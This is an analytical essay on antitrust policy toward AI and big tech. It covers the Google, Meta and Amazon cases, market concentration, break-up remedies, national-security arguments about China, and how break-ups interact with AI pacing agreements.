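The Digital Markets Act goes further by imposing duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring proof of abuse. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. If a gatekeeper repeatedly breaks the rules, the Commission can break it up or ban it from making acquisitions.

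The American and European systems have already disagreed about the same conduct. In September 2026 an American judge let Google keep its advertising exchange, while the European Commission had said that only selling part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

Europe is not reliably faster, however. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over contracts it used between 2006 and 2016. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that a court annulled the fine in 2024 and that in November 2026, ten years after the contracts ended, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reopening the case.

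### The record in American courts

| Case | Complaint | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld the break-up, May 1911 | 4½ years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up took effect, January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Break-up order reversed, June 2001; conduct remedies approved, November 2002 | 4½ years |
| Google search | October 2020 | Conduct remedies, September 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
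| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | Nearly 5 years, with no remedy |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Conduct remedies, September 2026 | Just over 3½ years |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Trial due in late March 2027 | 3½ years before trial |

Both successful break-ups followed existing divisions. Standard Oil was a holding company whose refineries and pipelines belonged to separately incorporated firms, so the court could split it into 34 companies by distributing those firms' shares. At AT&T, regional subsidiaries already ran the local telephone networks. The company agreed in a 1982 settlement to give up those subsidiaries and keep its long-distance and equipment businesses.

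In the Microsoft case, a judge ordered the company to separate Windows from its applications, such as Office. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the break-up order, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had talked to journalists during the case. The government then settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct.

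Google's search case followed a similar path. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Android too if other remedies failed. He refused because the department had not shown that Chrome was closely enough linked to the monopoly, or that rules on Google's conduct would be inadequate. He instead ordered Google to share data with rival search engines and supply them with search results.

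At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed. Google says it earned its dominance. The government wants to stop it from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). State enforcers say that without a ban on paying for default placement, Google can buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The D.C. Circuit will hear the appeals in January 2027.

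The advertising case was a better test of break-ups because Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully acquired its monopolies as well as maintained them. Google had tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space. Brinkema said the question of a break-up was "arguably closer" than in the search case, but refused to order one. Lawful causes, including investment by Google and demand from advertisers who used its search engine, had contributed substantially to Google's position.

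She also had practical objections. The government never identified a viable buyer for AdX, which relies on Google infrastructure containing more than 100 million lines of code. Comparable migrations have taken five to eight years, while Google could carry out all the conduct remedies within 15 months. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* adds that a court would almost certainly have suspended a forced sale during the appeal, possibly for years.

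Under Brinkema's order, Google must end the tie, give competing software access to AdX bids on equal terms, and let publishers take their data elsewhere. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years, not the 15 the government requested. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", but Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge expects Google to keep control of the market (*The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, 2026). Neither has results to cite yet. In November the parties were still working out the final judgment, after disagreeing about deadlines and who should do the monitoring.

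Meta won outright when the FTC sued it for buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, deals that regulators had not opposed at the time. Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts, Gulf News' *Monopoly case* reports. An FTC official called it a fundamental error to judge Meta's position only at the time of the trial. The agency has asked the D.C. Circuit to reinstate the case, and the court will also hear that appeal in January, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

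The FTC accuses Amazon of setting an artificial floor under online retail prices. Koenig (2026), in *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, reports that a judge refused in October 2026 to postpone the trial. The case is about Amazon's online store, not its cloud business. None of these cases began as an attempt to deal with AI, and the Justice Department sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT was released.

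### Where AI is concentrated

Some layers of the AI industry are more concentrated than others. TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and outside estimates that year commonly gave Nvidia 80% or more of the AI chip market, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. In search, one of the main ways to bring AI to consumers, Mehta found that Google handled nearly 90% of American queries.

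No single company has a majority of the cloud market. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. For AI models sold to businesses, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and the 2023 American merger guidelines treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The big three cloud companies contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410. None of the others had more than about 4%, so the total is below 1,600. The three model companies contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. By this measure the market for models is more concentrated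 than the cloud market, although Sitaraman considers the model layer more competitive. The two sets of figures come from different methods, and the cloud figures include much computing unrelated to AI.

Investment ties make the industry more concentrated than market shares suggest. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and held about 27% of it after the company restructured in October 2025. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI laboratory and buys computing power from Google.

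The FTC has looked at these ties but has not brought a case against them. In 2024 it began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In 2025 it warned that Microsoft's investment could give the company an unfair advantage, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. A separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft, opened in November 2024, is more likely to lead to a lawsuit. It covers software licences that may make it expensive to use Windows and Office on rival clouds, and how Microsoft bundles AI into its products. The FTC has also asked whether investing in OpenAI led Microsoft to abandon its own competing AI projects.

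The FTC's newest inquiry into AI companies concerns consumer protection rather than competition. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over harms to consumers, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this investigation from the 2024 study. The new investigation relies on the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it could lead to rules on how the companies behave but is unlikely to lead to a break-up.

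### Whether any laboratory has a monopoly on models

No AI laboratory has a monopoly under the ordinary test. Anthropic's 40% share of the business market is well below the 60 to 64% that Judge Learned Hand doubted was enough for a monopoly, and the leader changes quickly. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of that market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case in consumer chatbots. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to chatbot sites in January 2026, but that was down from about 87% a year earlier. The fall matters because, if the D.C. Circuit upholds Boasberg's approach, the government will have to show that a monopoly still exists at the time of trial. That may be five years after it began investigating, and a market that moves this fast will often have changed by then.

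Competition can be weak even without a monopoly. Three or four companies can dominate a market together, and section 2 of the Sherman Act does not apply to them if each acts alone. Section 1 covers agreements between competitors, so it matters for pacing agreements.

Merger law would be much more effective. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so combining Anthropic and OpenAI would add 2 × 40 × 27 = 2,160 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed illegal, so the government could probably stop two leading laboratories from merging even though it could not split either of them.

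### The tools compared

| Tool | Legal route in the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Selling off a business | Section 2 or Clayton Act case, or a new law | Proving causation and finding a buyer |
| Separating cloud from models | Probably a new law | Untangling shared infrastructure |
| Blocking acquisitions and partnerships | Clayton Act | Deals designed to avoid merger rules |
| Data sharing | Court order after a violation, or a new law | Slow to set up; privacy |
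| Common-carrier duties | A new law | Setting prices when chips are scarce |

Selling the cloud companies' stakes in AI companies would be the easiest separation. It requires no code to be migrated, and Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded since November 2026, so anyone can buy them. But it might change less than Sharma hopes. When OpenAI restructured, it promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and selling the shares would not cancel that contract.

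Regulators' power to block a partnership depends on whether it counts as an acquisition. Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships as the FTC and concluded that it had no power to review any of them as a merger. Companies can also get much of what an acquisition would give them without buying another company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the AI company Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology, but Inflection continued to exist.

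Data sharing may help AI companies directly. In November 2026, technical experts overseeing the search remedy told the court that Google's results could be shared with generative AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on retrieved documents (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Much of the benefit to a chatbot company would come from grounding, so this restriction could determine how useful the remedy is to Google's AI competitors.

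Sitaraman's proposal would treat AI infrastructure as a common carrier, like a railway that has to serve every customer on the same terms. Amazon could keep its stake in Anthropic but could not give Anthropic chips ahead of other customers. Congress could impose this rule without proving misconduct or dividing data centres. But the rule would need an exception for dangerous customers, because otherwise a company could not refuse a suspected hacker.

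Critics of the advertising decision doubt that rules of this sort can replace separation. Karina Montoya, in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (2026), recalls the plaintiffs' argument that Google would find ways to exploit its control as long as it owned every layer. A company that owns both a cloud business and an AI laboratory always has a reason to favour the laboratory, and a regulator has to notice each time it does. Separation removes that reason, so the case for it is strongest where favouritism is hard to detect, as it probably is when scarce chips are allocated.

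### Cutting Google into three

Breaking up Google could mean splitting it into a cloud company, an AI laboratory and a company that owned search, Chrome and Android. That would take an act of Congress, because judges have found that Google has monopolies only in search and advertising, and it isn't plausible that its exclusive search contracts created its cloud business.

If Google's cloud business were separated from its AI laboratory, the laboratory would have to rent the chips it now gets from its parent. The cloud company would have no reason to favour Google's model, Gemini, when chips were short, which would help Anthropic, a large customer for Google's chips. But the laboratory would lose its parent's money. Advertising provided about 73% of the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust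 monitor, US judge finds*. An independent laboratory would have to please outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and could be under more pressure to release models quickly.

In the race models, adding teams usually makes development more dangerous. Spinning off the cloud business would leave the number of frontier developers the same, because Google's laboratory already competes with the others. Splitting a laboratory in two would add a competitor. Letting the new cloud company start its own laboratory would also add one, so the law would have to forbid it.

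If Google's AI laboratory were separated from its search business, the search company could choose any model to answer its users' questions, and OpenAI or Anthropic could bid to supply it. Gemini would lose its automatic position on Google's search page and on Android phones, as well as its access to what people search for. But the laboratory could pay to remain the default, as Google now pays Apple. Judge Mehta's order already stops Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app, and banning payments as well might achieve much of what the separation would, without breaking up the company.

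**Cloud from search.** Separating Google's cloud business from search would do the least for competition in AI and need the most engineering. Search runs on the same infrastructure that Google's cloud customers rent, so the search company would depend on the cloud company for years. The main effect would be that advertising profits could no longer pay for data centres. Investment in AI would probably slow, which might or might not help China.

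If Congress passed the law in 2027 and the work took as long as the migrations in the advertising case, Google would finish separating between 2032 and 2035. Selling an equity stake or banning a payment would take only months.

### Whether smaller companies would leave governments freer

Advocates of break-ups want lower prices, but they also expect weaker companies to leave governments freer to choose public-good AI. The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason in 1965 to expect some political effect. A company that dominates an industry collects most of the benefit of a favourable law, so it will pay for lobbying by itself, whereas each of ten companies sharing the benefit would rather let the others pay.

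Some evidence supports his view. Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found in 2021 that American companies tended to spend more on lobbying after they merged. This does not show that a company would spend less after a breakup, since the new companies would keep its lobbyists and contacts. Lobbying spending is also only a rough measure of influence.

The history of break-ups is less encouraging. After the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, its shareholders owned the same proportion of each new company as they had of the original. John D. Rockefeller therefore still held about a quarter of each, and he became richer as the shares rose. In 1926 Congress gave oil producers a generous tax allowance that lasted almost 50 years. In January 1953 President Truman ended a criminal investigation of the big oil companies, including several of Standard Oil's successors, on national-security grounds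 and had the Justice Department bring a civil case instead. The industry had many more companies by then and was still powerful in Washington.

AT&T's case is more mixed. After the 1984 breakup, the regional and long-distance companies wanted different laws and lobbied against each other for years. Legislators could hear well-funded arguments on both sides, which helps a government decide. But the regional companies persuaded Congress in 1996 to let them into the long-distance business, and then merged with one another. By the end of 2006, one of them had bought AT&T itself, taken its name and absorbed three of the other six.

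Neither case is a clean test. Oil became far more important to the economy after 1911, so an intact Standard Oil might have been even more influential than the companies it was split into.

Breaking up monopolies would also have missed many of the companies that used the race with China in their lobbying. OpenAI, Scale AI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, for example, were not monopolies, so a break-up of Google or Amazon would have left them untouched.

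## Whether break-ups would hand the lead to China

The companies that a break-up would affect also warn about China. When Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in his notes. Laskai and Foster, in an essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, call this the most persuasive argument he made there. The full national-champion argument has four premises.

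1. Frontier AI needs spending that only giant companies can fund.
2. Break-ups would cut that spending.
3. China would not weaken its own giants.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than leaving a few American companies with too much power.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defends all four. Its paper *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* says the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. It argues that breaking them up would "splinter" this work, because smaller companies could not pool their money for the largest projects. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* adds that the federal government is too deep in debt to match Chinese subsidies, so the companies have to pay.

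Two other think tanks made similar arguments in mid-2025. In *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America’s AI Edge*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute worried that antitrust enforcers are attacking the businesses that pay for AI. If they succeed, it wrote, the answer to who will fund the most advanced work "may come in Mandarin or Cantonese." The R Street Institute pointed to the $320 billion that the largest companies had committed to AI for that year. It did not ask for immunity, but it wanted enforcers to punish particular violations rather than size.

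### Who pays for frontier AI

The sums have grown since then. In 2026 Tom's Hardware put planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the year at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune. These budgets also pay for search, advertising and cloud services, so they greatly exceed the cost of training a frontier model.

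ITIF's examples suggest that a developer can reach the frontier without being a tech giant. They are GPT-4, which cost far more than $100 million in computing alone, and Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI built GPT-4, and none of the three partners is among the five companies that ITIF is defending.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised large sums as independent companies. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and Anthropic $30 billion. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

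But the giants supplied much of this money. Amazon promised $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion, and Nvidia promised another $30 billion. The laboratories now also earn a lot from customers. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and unnamed sources told Axios in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Each figure is less than a third of Amazon's planned capital spending, so neither laboratory could easily build all the data centres it needs from its own income.

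Frontier AI therefore needs a funder with a great deal of capital, but the funder and the laboratory can be separate companies. If a court made Amazon sell its shares in Anthropic, Anthropic would keep the money Amazon had already invested. A ban on future investment by cloud companies would do more damage, because it would cut off one of the laboratories' largest sources of money.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese models

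DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund owns, released its low-cost reasoning model in January 2025. Nvidia then lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Both sides of the break-up debate cited the event as evidence.

Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more* (2025) makes the case for competition. Beijing had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba with money and policy, yet the breakthrough came from DeepSeek, which was outside that group. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups too. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, but managers held it back, perhaps because it threatened the company's search business. The article's position does not favour Brookings' donors, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

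ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* replies that the start-ups depended on the giants. Google researchers invented the transformer, Amazon pioneered cloud computing, and the giants financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that the giants were useful to the start-ups, but not that each had to own search engines, online shops and cloud services together to be useful.

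People often understate what DeepSeek's model cost. The company's technical report on V3, the base for its reasoning model, puts the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also learned from open models that others had published. Its success is good evidence that a small company can catch up cheaply, but only weak evidence that one can lead on a similar budget.

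Chinese open-weight models still trailed the leading closed models in September 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The 12-point gap is hard to convert into time, because the top score had risen from 53 to 58 in a few weeks that month. Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones is easier to interpret, but he has a commercial interest in the subject.

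Alibaba and Tencent have invested in the start-ups that make GLM and Kimi. China's AI industry now looks rather like America's, with older technology giants partly funding young labs.

### How a break-up would change American spending

The Competitive Enterprise Institute fears that the courts will remove income such as Instagram's, which was $32.4 billion in 2021, or 27% of Meta's revenue. But a forced sale would transfer that income to new owners, who could invest it in AI or pay it out as dividends. Meta could no longer spend Instagram's profits on a laboratory that does not yet cover its own costs.

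That is a real loss for research that outside investors would not fund. Laskai and Foster note that DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014, lost over half a billion dollars in 2018, long before AI models had many paying users. But investors are now much more willing to fund AI laboratories.

Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, expects the companies to stay rich after a break-up, since Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram. He also wants the government to pay for more research, including research that might threaten the companies' businesses. Public money is a much weaker substitute for the companies' spending today than when he wrote. Replacing a tenth of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 would cost about $72 billion a year, 22 times what the federal government spent on AI in 2022.

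Smaller companies might need less money for the same results. Laskai and Foster summarise research finding that larger companies produce fewer innovations per research dollar, and that those innovations tend to be incremental. ITIF objects that patent counts miss the few projects that need concentrated spending. This objection has force for training frontier models, because ten companies with 10,000 chips each cannot easily do the work of one company with 100,000.

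Antitrust cases have not stopped AI investment so far. ITIF complained in 2025 that investigations, laws and regulations had undermined the industry's ability to invest in AI. Alphabet was then defending cases over its search and advertising businesses. By July 2026, with one of them still undecided, it planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. But judges refused to order a break-up in either case, so nobody has seen how one would affect such spending.

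If a break-up led one company to cut back its AI work, the American lead might not shrink, because it depends on the best American model. In late September 2026 Anthropic had the two highest scores on the Artificial Analysis index, while the government's break-up cases concerned Google, Meta and Amazon. The danger to the lead would be greater if a break-up also disrupted Anthropic's supply of chips from Google and Amazon.

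Suppose the American lead is nine months, laboratories in both countries are advancing at the same speed, and a break-up slows every American laboratory by a quarter. The Americans would lose three months of their lead each year, and it would be gone after three years. If the slowdown were a tenth, the lead would last seven and a half years. Both slowdown figures are invented. But separating Google's shared infrastructure could take five to eight years, based on the migrations Judge Brinkema considered, so even a moderate slowdown could matter if it affected the whole industry for that long. Selling shares would cause almost no slowdown.

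### Copiers, televisions, telephones and cars

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argues that antitrust has already handed American industries to foreign rivals. His best example is Xerox. In 1972 the FTC accused the company of monopolising the copier market, and in 1975 Xerox settled by agreeing to license its patents to anyone. According to ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), it also had to give Japanese competitors blueprints and technical specifications. Xerox's share of the American market fell from about 95% to less than 14% within four years, and Japanese companies such as Canon and Sharp took most of what it lost.

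Mamrak confirms part of this account by comparing patenting in fields that the settlement affected with patenting in other fields. Xerox's competitors filed about 160 more American patent applications a year than they otherwise would have. Established Japanese companies accounted for most of the increase, and Mamrak found no effect on American firms. But Xerox reduced its own patenting only modestly, and American customers got cheaper and better copiers. The Japanese companies made small machines for a part of the market that Xerox had ignored, while IBM and Kodak competed for its largest customers.

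The FTC made Xerox share its technology with everyone, including foreign rivals, but did not break the company up. If a court made Google sell a business to an American buyer, no technology would go abroad, so the Xerox case is a better warning about orders to share data or license inventions than about break-ups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* lists data-sharing requirements alongside break-ups among the remedies that may have unintended consequences.

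Atkinson tells a similar story about televisions. In 1958 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) settled a case by putting some 100 colour television patents into a royalty-free pool and offering at least 12,000 others free to anyone, Time reported that year. Atkinson writes in American Compass that RCA had relied on licensing income and now had to earn it abroad, mainly from Japanese companies. He thinks RCA would probably have survived as a leading television maker without the case. That is hard to know, because RCA also bought a car-rental company and a frozen-food business, and lost about $580 million on a video player that sold poorly.

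AT&T is the only company among Atkinson's cases that the government broke up. ITIF blames the 1984 break-up for the decline of Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, and for foreign companies' dominance of the telephone equipment market. The dates make this doubtful, because AT&T kept its equipment business in 1984 and spun it off as Lucent in 1996. Lazonick and March report that the business had sales of over $20 billion in 1995 and grew by more than 17% a year until 1999. They examine how its growth strategy during the internet boom contributed to its near-bankruptcy when the boom ended.

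CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts antitrust among several causes of the American decline in telecommunications, but considers the government's failure to monitor the decline a bigger problem. Laskai and Foster cite Atkinson's own article in *American Affairs*, "Who Lost Lucent?", for other causes, including short-term financial pressure and a hands-off approach to technical standards.

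Wu, in *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, argues that the break-up of AT&T also helped the online services and equipment makers that later created the American internet industry. Even Crandall (2016), who finds little evidence in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* that break-ups work, makes an exception for AT&T. He still calls that break-up "overkill", because he thinks a simple regulatory rule would have achieved the same result.

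Wu, who worked on competition policy in the Biden White House, compares two industries where the government brought major monopoly cases with two where it did not. Here are their average growth rates from 1960 to 2007, when the whole economy grew by 3.45% a year.

| Industry | Major monopoly cases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and software | Yes | 20–35% |
| Telecommunications and IT services | Yes | 6–8% |
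| Cars | No | 2.4% |
| Aerospace | No | 1.2% |

Four industries are too few to show that antitrust caused the difference. Computer chips became cheaper every year whatever the Justice Department did, and Wu accepts that computing may have had more room to grow. But the figures are evidence against the claim that antitrust cases always cripple an industry.

Wu's history of the car industry is more useful, because Washington spared the leading company and foreign rivals still gained ground. In the late 1950s, when foreign cars had 1% of the American market, George Romney, the head of a smaller carmaker, warned that Detroit faced too little competition to keep its products modern. In the 1960s the Justice Department drafted a complaint to separate Chevrolet from the rest of General Motors, which had 55% of the market, but never filed it. By the 1980s foreign cars had about 30%. Romney's warning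 does not prove that a break-up would have prevented Detroit's losses.

Xerox and General Motors both lost customers to Japanese companies with smaller, cheaper products. An antitrust order against Xerox helped its Japanese rivals, but General Motors lost customers without such an order. Cheap Chinese open-weight models pose a similar threat to American AI companies, and that threat would remain even if the government did not break up Google.

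### China's treatment of its own platforms

ITIF says that China has never cracked down on its technology companies for being too big, and that Alibaba suffered because its founder, Jack Ma, went against the Communist Party's leaders. The timing fits that explanation, since Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020 and within two weeks they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

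Part of the campaign, however, was ordinary antitrust enforcement, with cases that an American or European regulator might also have brought. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. That October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct. It also blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies backed by Tencent and ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights.

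Other measures had different aims. China's internet regulator investigated the ride-hailing company Didi over data security, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Ma's speech may explain when the campaign began, but it cannot explain all of these measures.

China did weaken its own technology giants. Alibaba lost more than half its market value between October 2020 and the end of 2021. But the national-champion argument is right that Chinese regulators never forced a platform company to split. Alibaba announced its own plan in 2023 to divide into six units, then cancelled the separation of its cloud business, citing American chip controls. Beijing later repaired relations with the companies, and Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, attended a meeting between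 Xi Jinping and business leaders in February 2025. The government wants these companies to build AI, so it is unlikely to act against them again soon.

The campaign does not prove that tough enforcement helps innovation either. DeepSeek succeeded after the campaign, but the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek did not compete with Alibaba or Meituan, and there is no clear link between the fines and its model.

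### Whether the giants make America safer

The best argument against breaking up the largest American technology companies is that the US government uses them for defense and intelligence. *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (Bateman, 2019), a commentary by a Carnegie Endowment researcher, gives two examples. Only Amazon and Microsoft were eligible to bid on JEDI, the single cloud network the Pentagon planned for the battlefield. American intelligence agencies can also compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and they learn more from platforms that people use all over the world. If break-ups created smaller American platforms that lost users to Alibaba or Baidu, the agencies would lose that information.

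Bateman also weighs the risks of leaving the companies intact. Social-media platforms helped terrorists recruit and foreign governments influence voters, Google opened a research centre in China, and Apple censored apps there. He thinks the companies' power let them avoid accountability. He does not oppose every break-up, but he wants courts to design any remedy with security in mind and Congress to hear from military and intelligence experts.

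Sitaraman goes further and argues that concentration harms security. In his view, a few giants that depend on China's market give Beijing leverage over the United States, whereas in a larger group some companies would sell elsewhere. He acknowledges the opposite possibility, that a monopolist can afford to refuse Chinese business and a struggling small company cannot, but rejects it because the giants were eager to enter China.

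That evidence shows how the largest companies behave, but not whether smaller ones would behave better. It also applies unevenly across the AI industry. Apple still makes many of its phones in China and Nvidia wants to sell chips there, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

Sitaraman's argument about government purchasing is stronger. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had awarded 67% of 183 major weapons contracts without competition. Sitaraman expects a similar lack of competition in AI, with high prices and suppliers too important to punish. Laskai and Foster see JEDI as a warning, because having only two bidders left the Pentagon with little bargaining power. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and the next year shared a new contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft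 and Oracle. This let it buy from the large companies it needed without depending on one of them.

Relying on one supplier can also multiply the damage from a single flaw. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows had about 94% of the market for personal-computer operating systems, and viruses that exploited it disabled large numbers of computers. Scale later helped, however, when Russian hackers compromised the SolarWinds network software and Microsoft sent out an update that quarantined the malicious program on a vast number of machines.

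### Antitrust in wartime

American governments have often put security ahead of antitrust. During the First World War, President Wilson and Chief Justice White agreed to suspend pending antitrust cases. During the Second World War, the Justice Department dropped or postponed cases against Standard Oil, DuPont, General Electric and others, and businessmen it had investigated helped run the war economy. American factories then produced weapons at an extraordinary rate. According to Laskai and Foster, historians still disagree about whether this required the government to favour big business.

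The history of American aluminium does not fit the national-champion argument well. Alcoa had a near-monopoly before the Second World War and had limited its capacity, so mobilisation caused a severe shortage. The government worked with Alcoa to build publicly owned plants, then sold them to new competitors after the war. Laskai and Foster credit those sales, more than the antitrust case against Alcoa, with ending the monopoly. If the government financed AI data centres in a crisis, it could create competitors the same way, without breaking up any company.

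A wartime delay in antitrust enforcement can also continue after the war ends. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker, and Truman put the case off during the Korean War. The Defense Department then lobbied for a settlement, reached in 1956, that let AT&T keep Western Electric, and the telephone monopoly lasted until 1984. Competition with China has no obvious end, so a promise to resume antitrust enforcement after the United States wins might never be carried out.

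Laskai and Foster conclude that break-ups have rarely caused the security harms people predicted. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because presidents often stopped the cases that worried the military most. However, *How will national security considerations affect antitrust*, a survey of cases over the past century, finds that economic concerns have increasingly gained weight when they conflict with national security, and that the president often makes the final decision.

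The AT&T case shows how a government can break up a company that its armed forces depend on. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Pentagon's command systems relied on AT&T's network and asked President Reagan to stop the case, but Reagan refused. Judge Harold Greene made the Justice Department address the Pentagon's objections, so the final plan included a central control centre that could run the separated networks in a nuclear war. A court that separated Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory could similarly require both companies to keep supplying the Pentagon during the split.

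## Whether break-ups and safety agreements work against each other

A break-up might increase the number of AI companies that have to agree to a slowdown. Antitrust law, the usual tool for a break-up, also punishes competitors for agreeing to hold back. Both are problems for the combined argument, which assumes that a government can divide the AI industry and also get it to slow down.

### How many companies have to agree

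In most of the race models, another developer near the frontier increases the danger. Separating a company's cloud business from its AI models, or having it sell its stake in a laboratory, would not necessarily add such a developer.

But an investment sometimes keeps the investor out of the race. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing AGI by itself. The companies dropped that term when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team the following month. If a court made a cloud company sell its stake in a laboratory, that might likewise push the company to build a rival laboratory. The court could forbid this, but Congress might later lift the ban, as it did for AT&T's former regional companies.

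Economists have a simple model of how many companies can keep a price-fixing agreement, and the same reasoning applies to an agreement to slow down. Suppose n companies equally share a profit of 1 in every period if they all keep the agreement. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, but then the others notice, the agreement collapses and nobody profits again. Let d be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)(1 + d + d² + …) = 1/(n(1 − d)) to each company, and cheating is worth 1. So nobody gains by cheating as long as n is no more than 1/(1 − d).

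A period lasts as long as cheating takes to notice, so faster detection raises d. If a company values a profit one year away at half of what it would be worth today, the limits are:

| Time to notice cheating | d | Most companies that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.50 | 2 |
| Six months | 0.71 | 3 |
| Three months | 0.84 | 6 |
| One month | 0.94 | 17 |

The numbers are invented, and a developer that broke a pacing agreement would probably not take the whole market. But the model suggests that good inspection can make up for having more companies. Adding a sixth developer would matter less than detecting breaches in three months instead of a year. Amodei's (2026) plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* starts with independent evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

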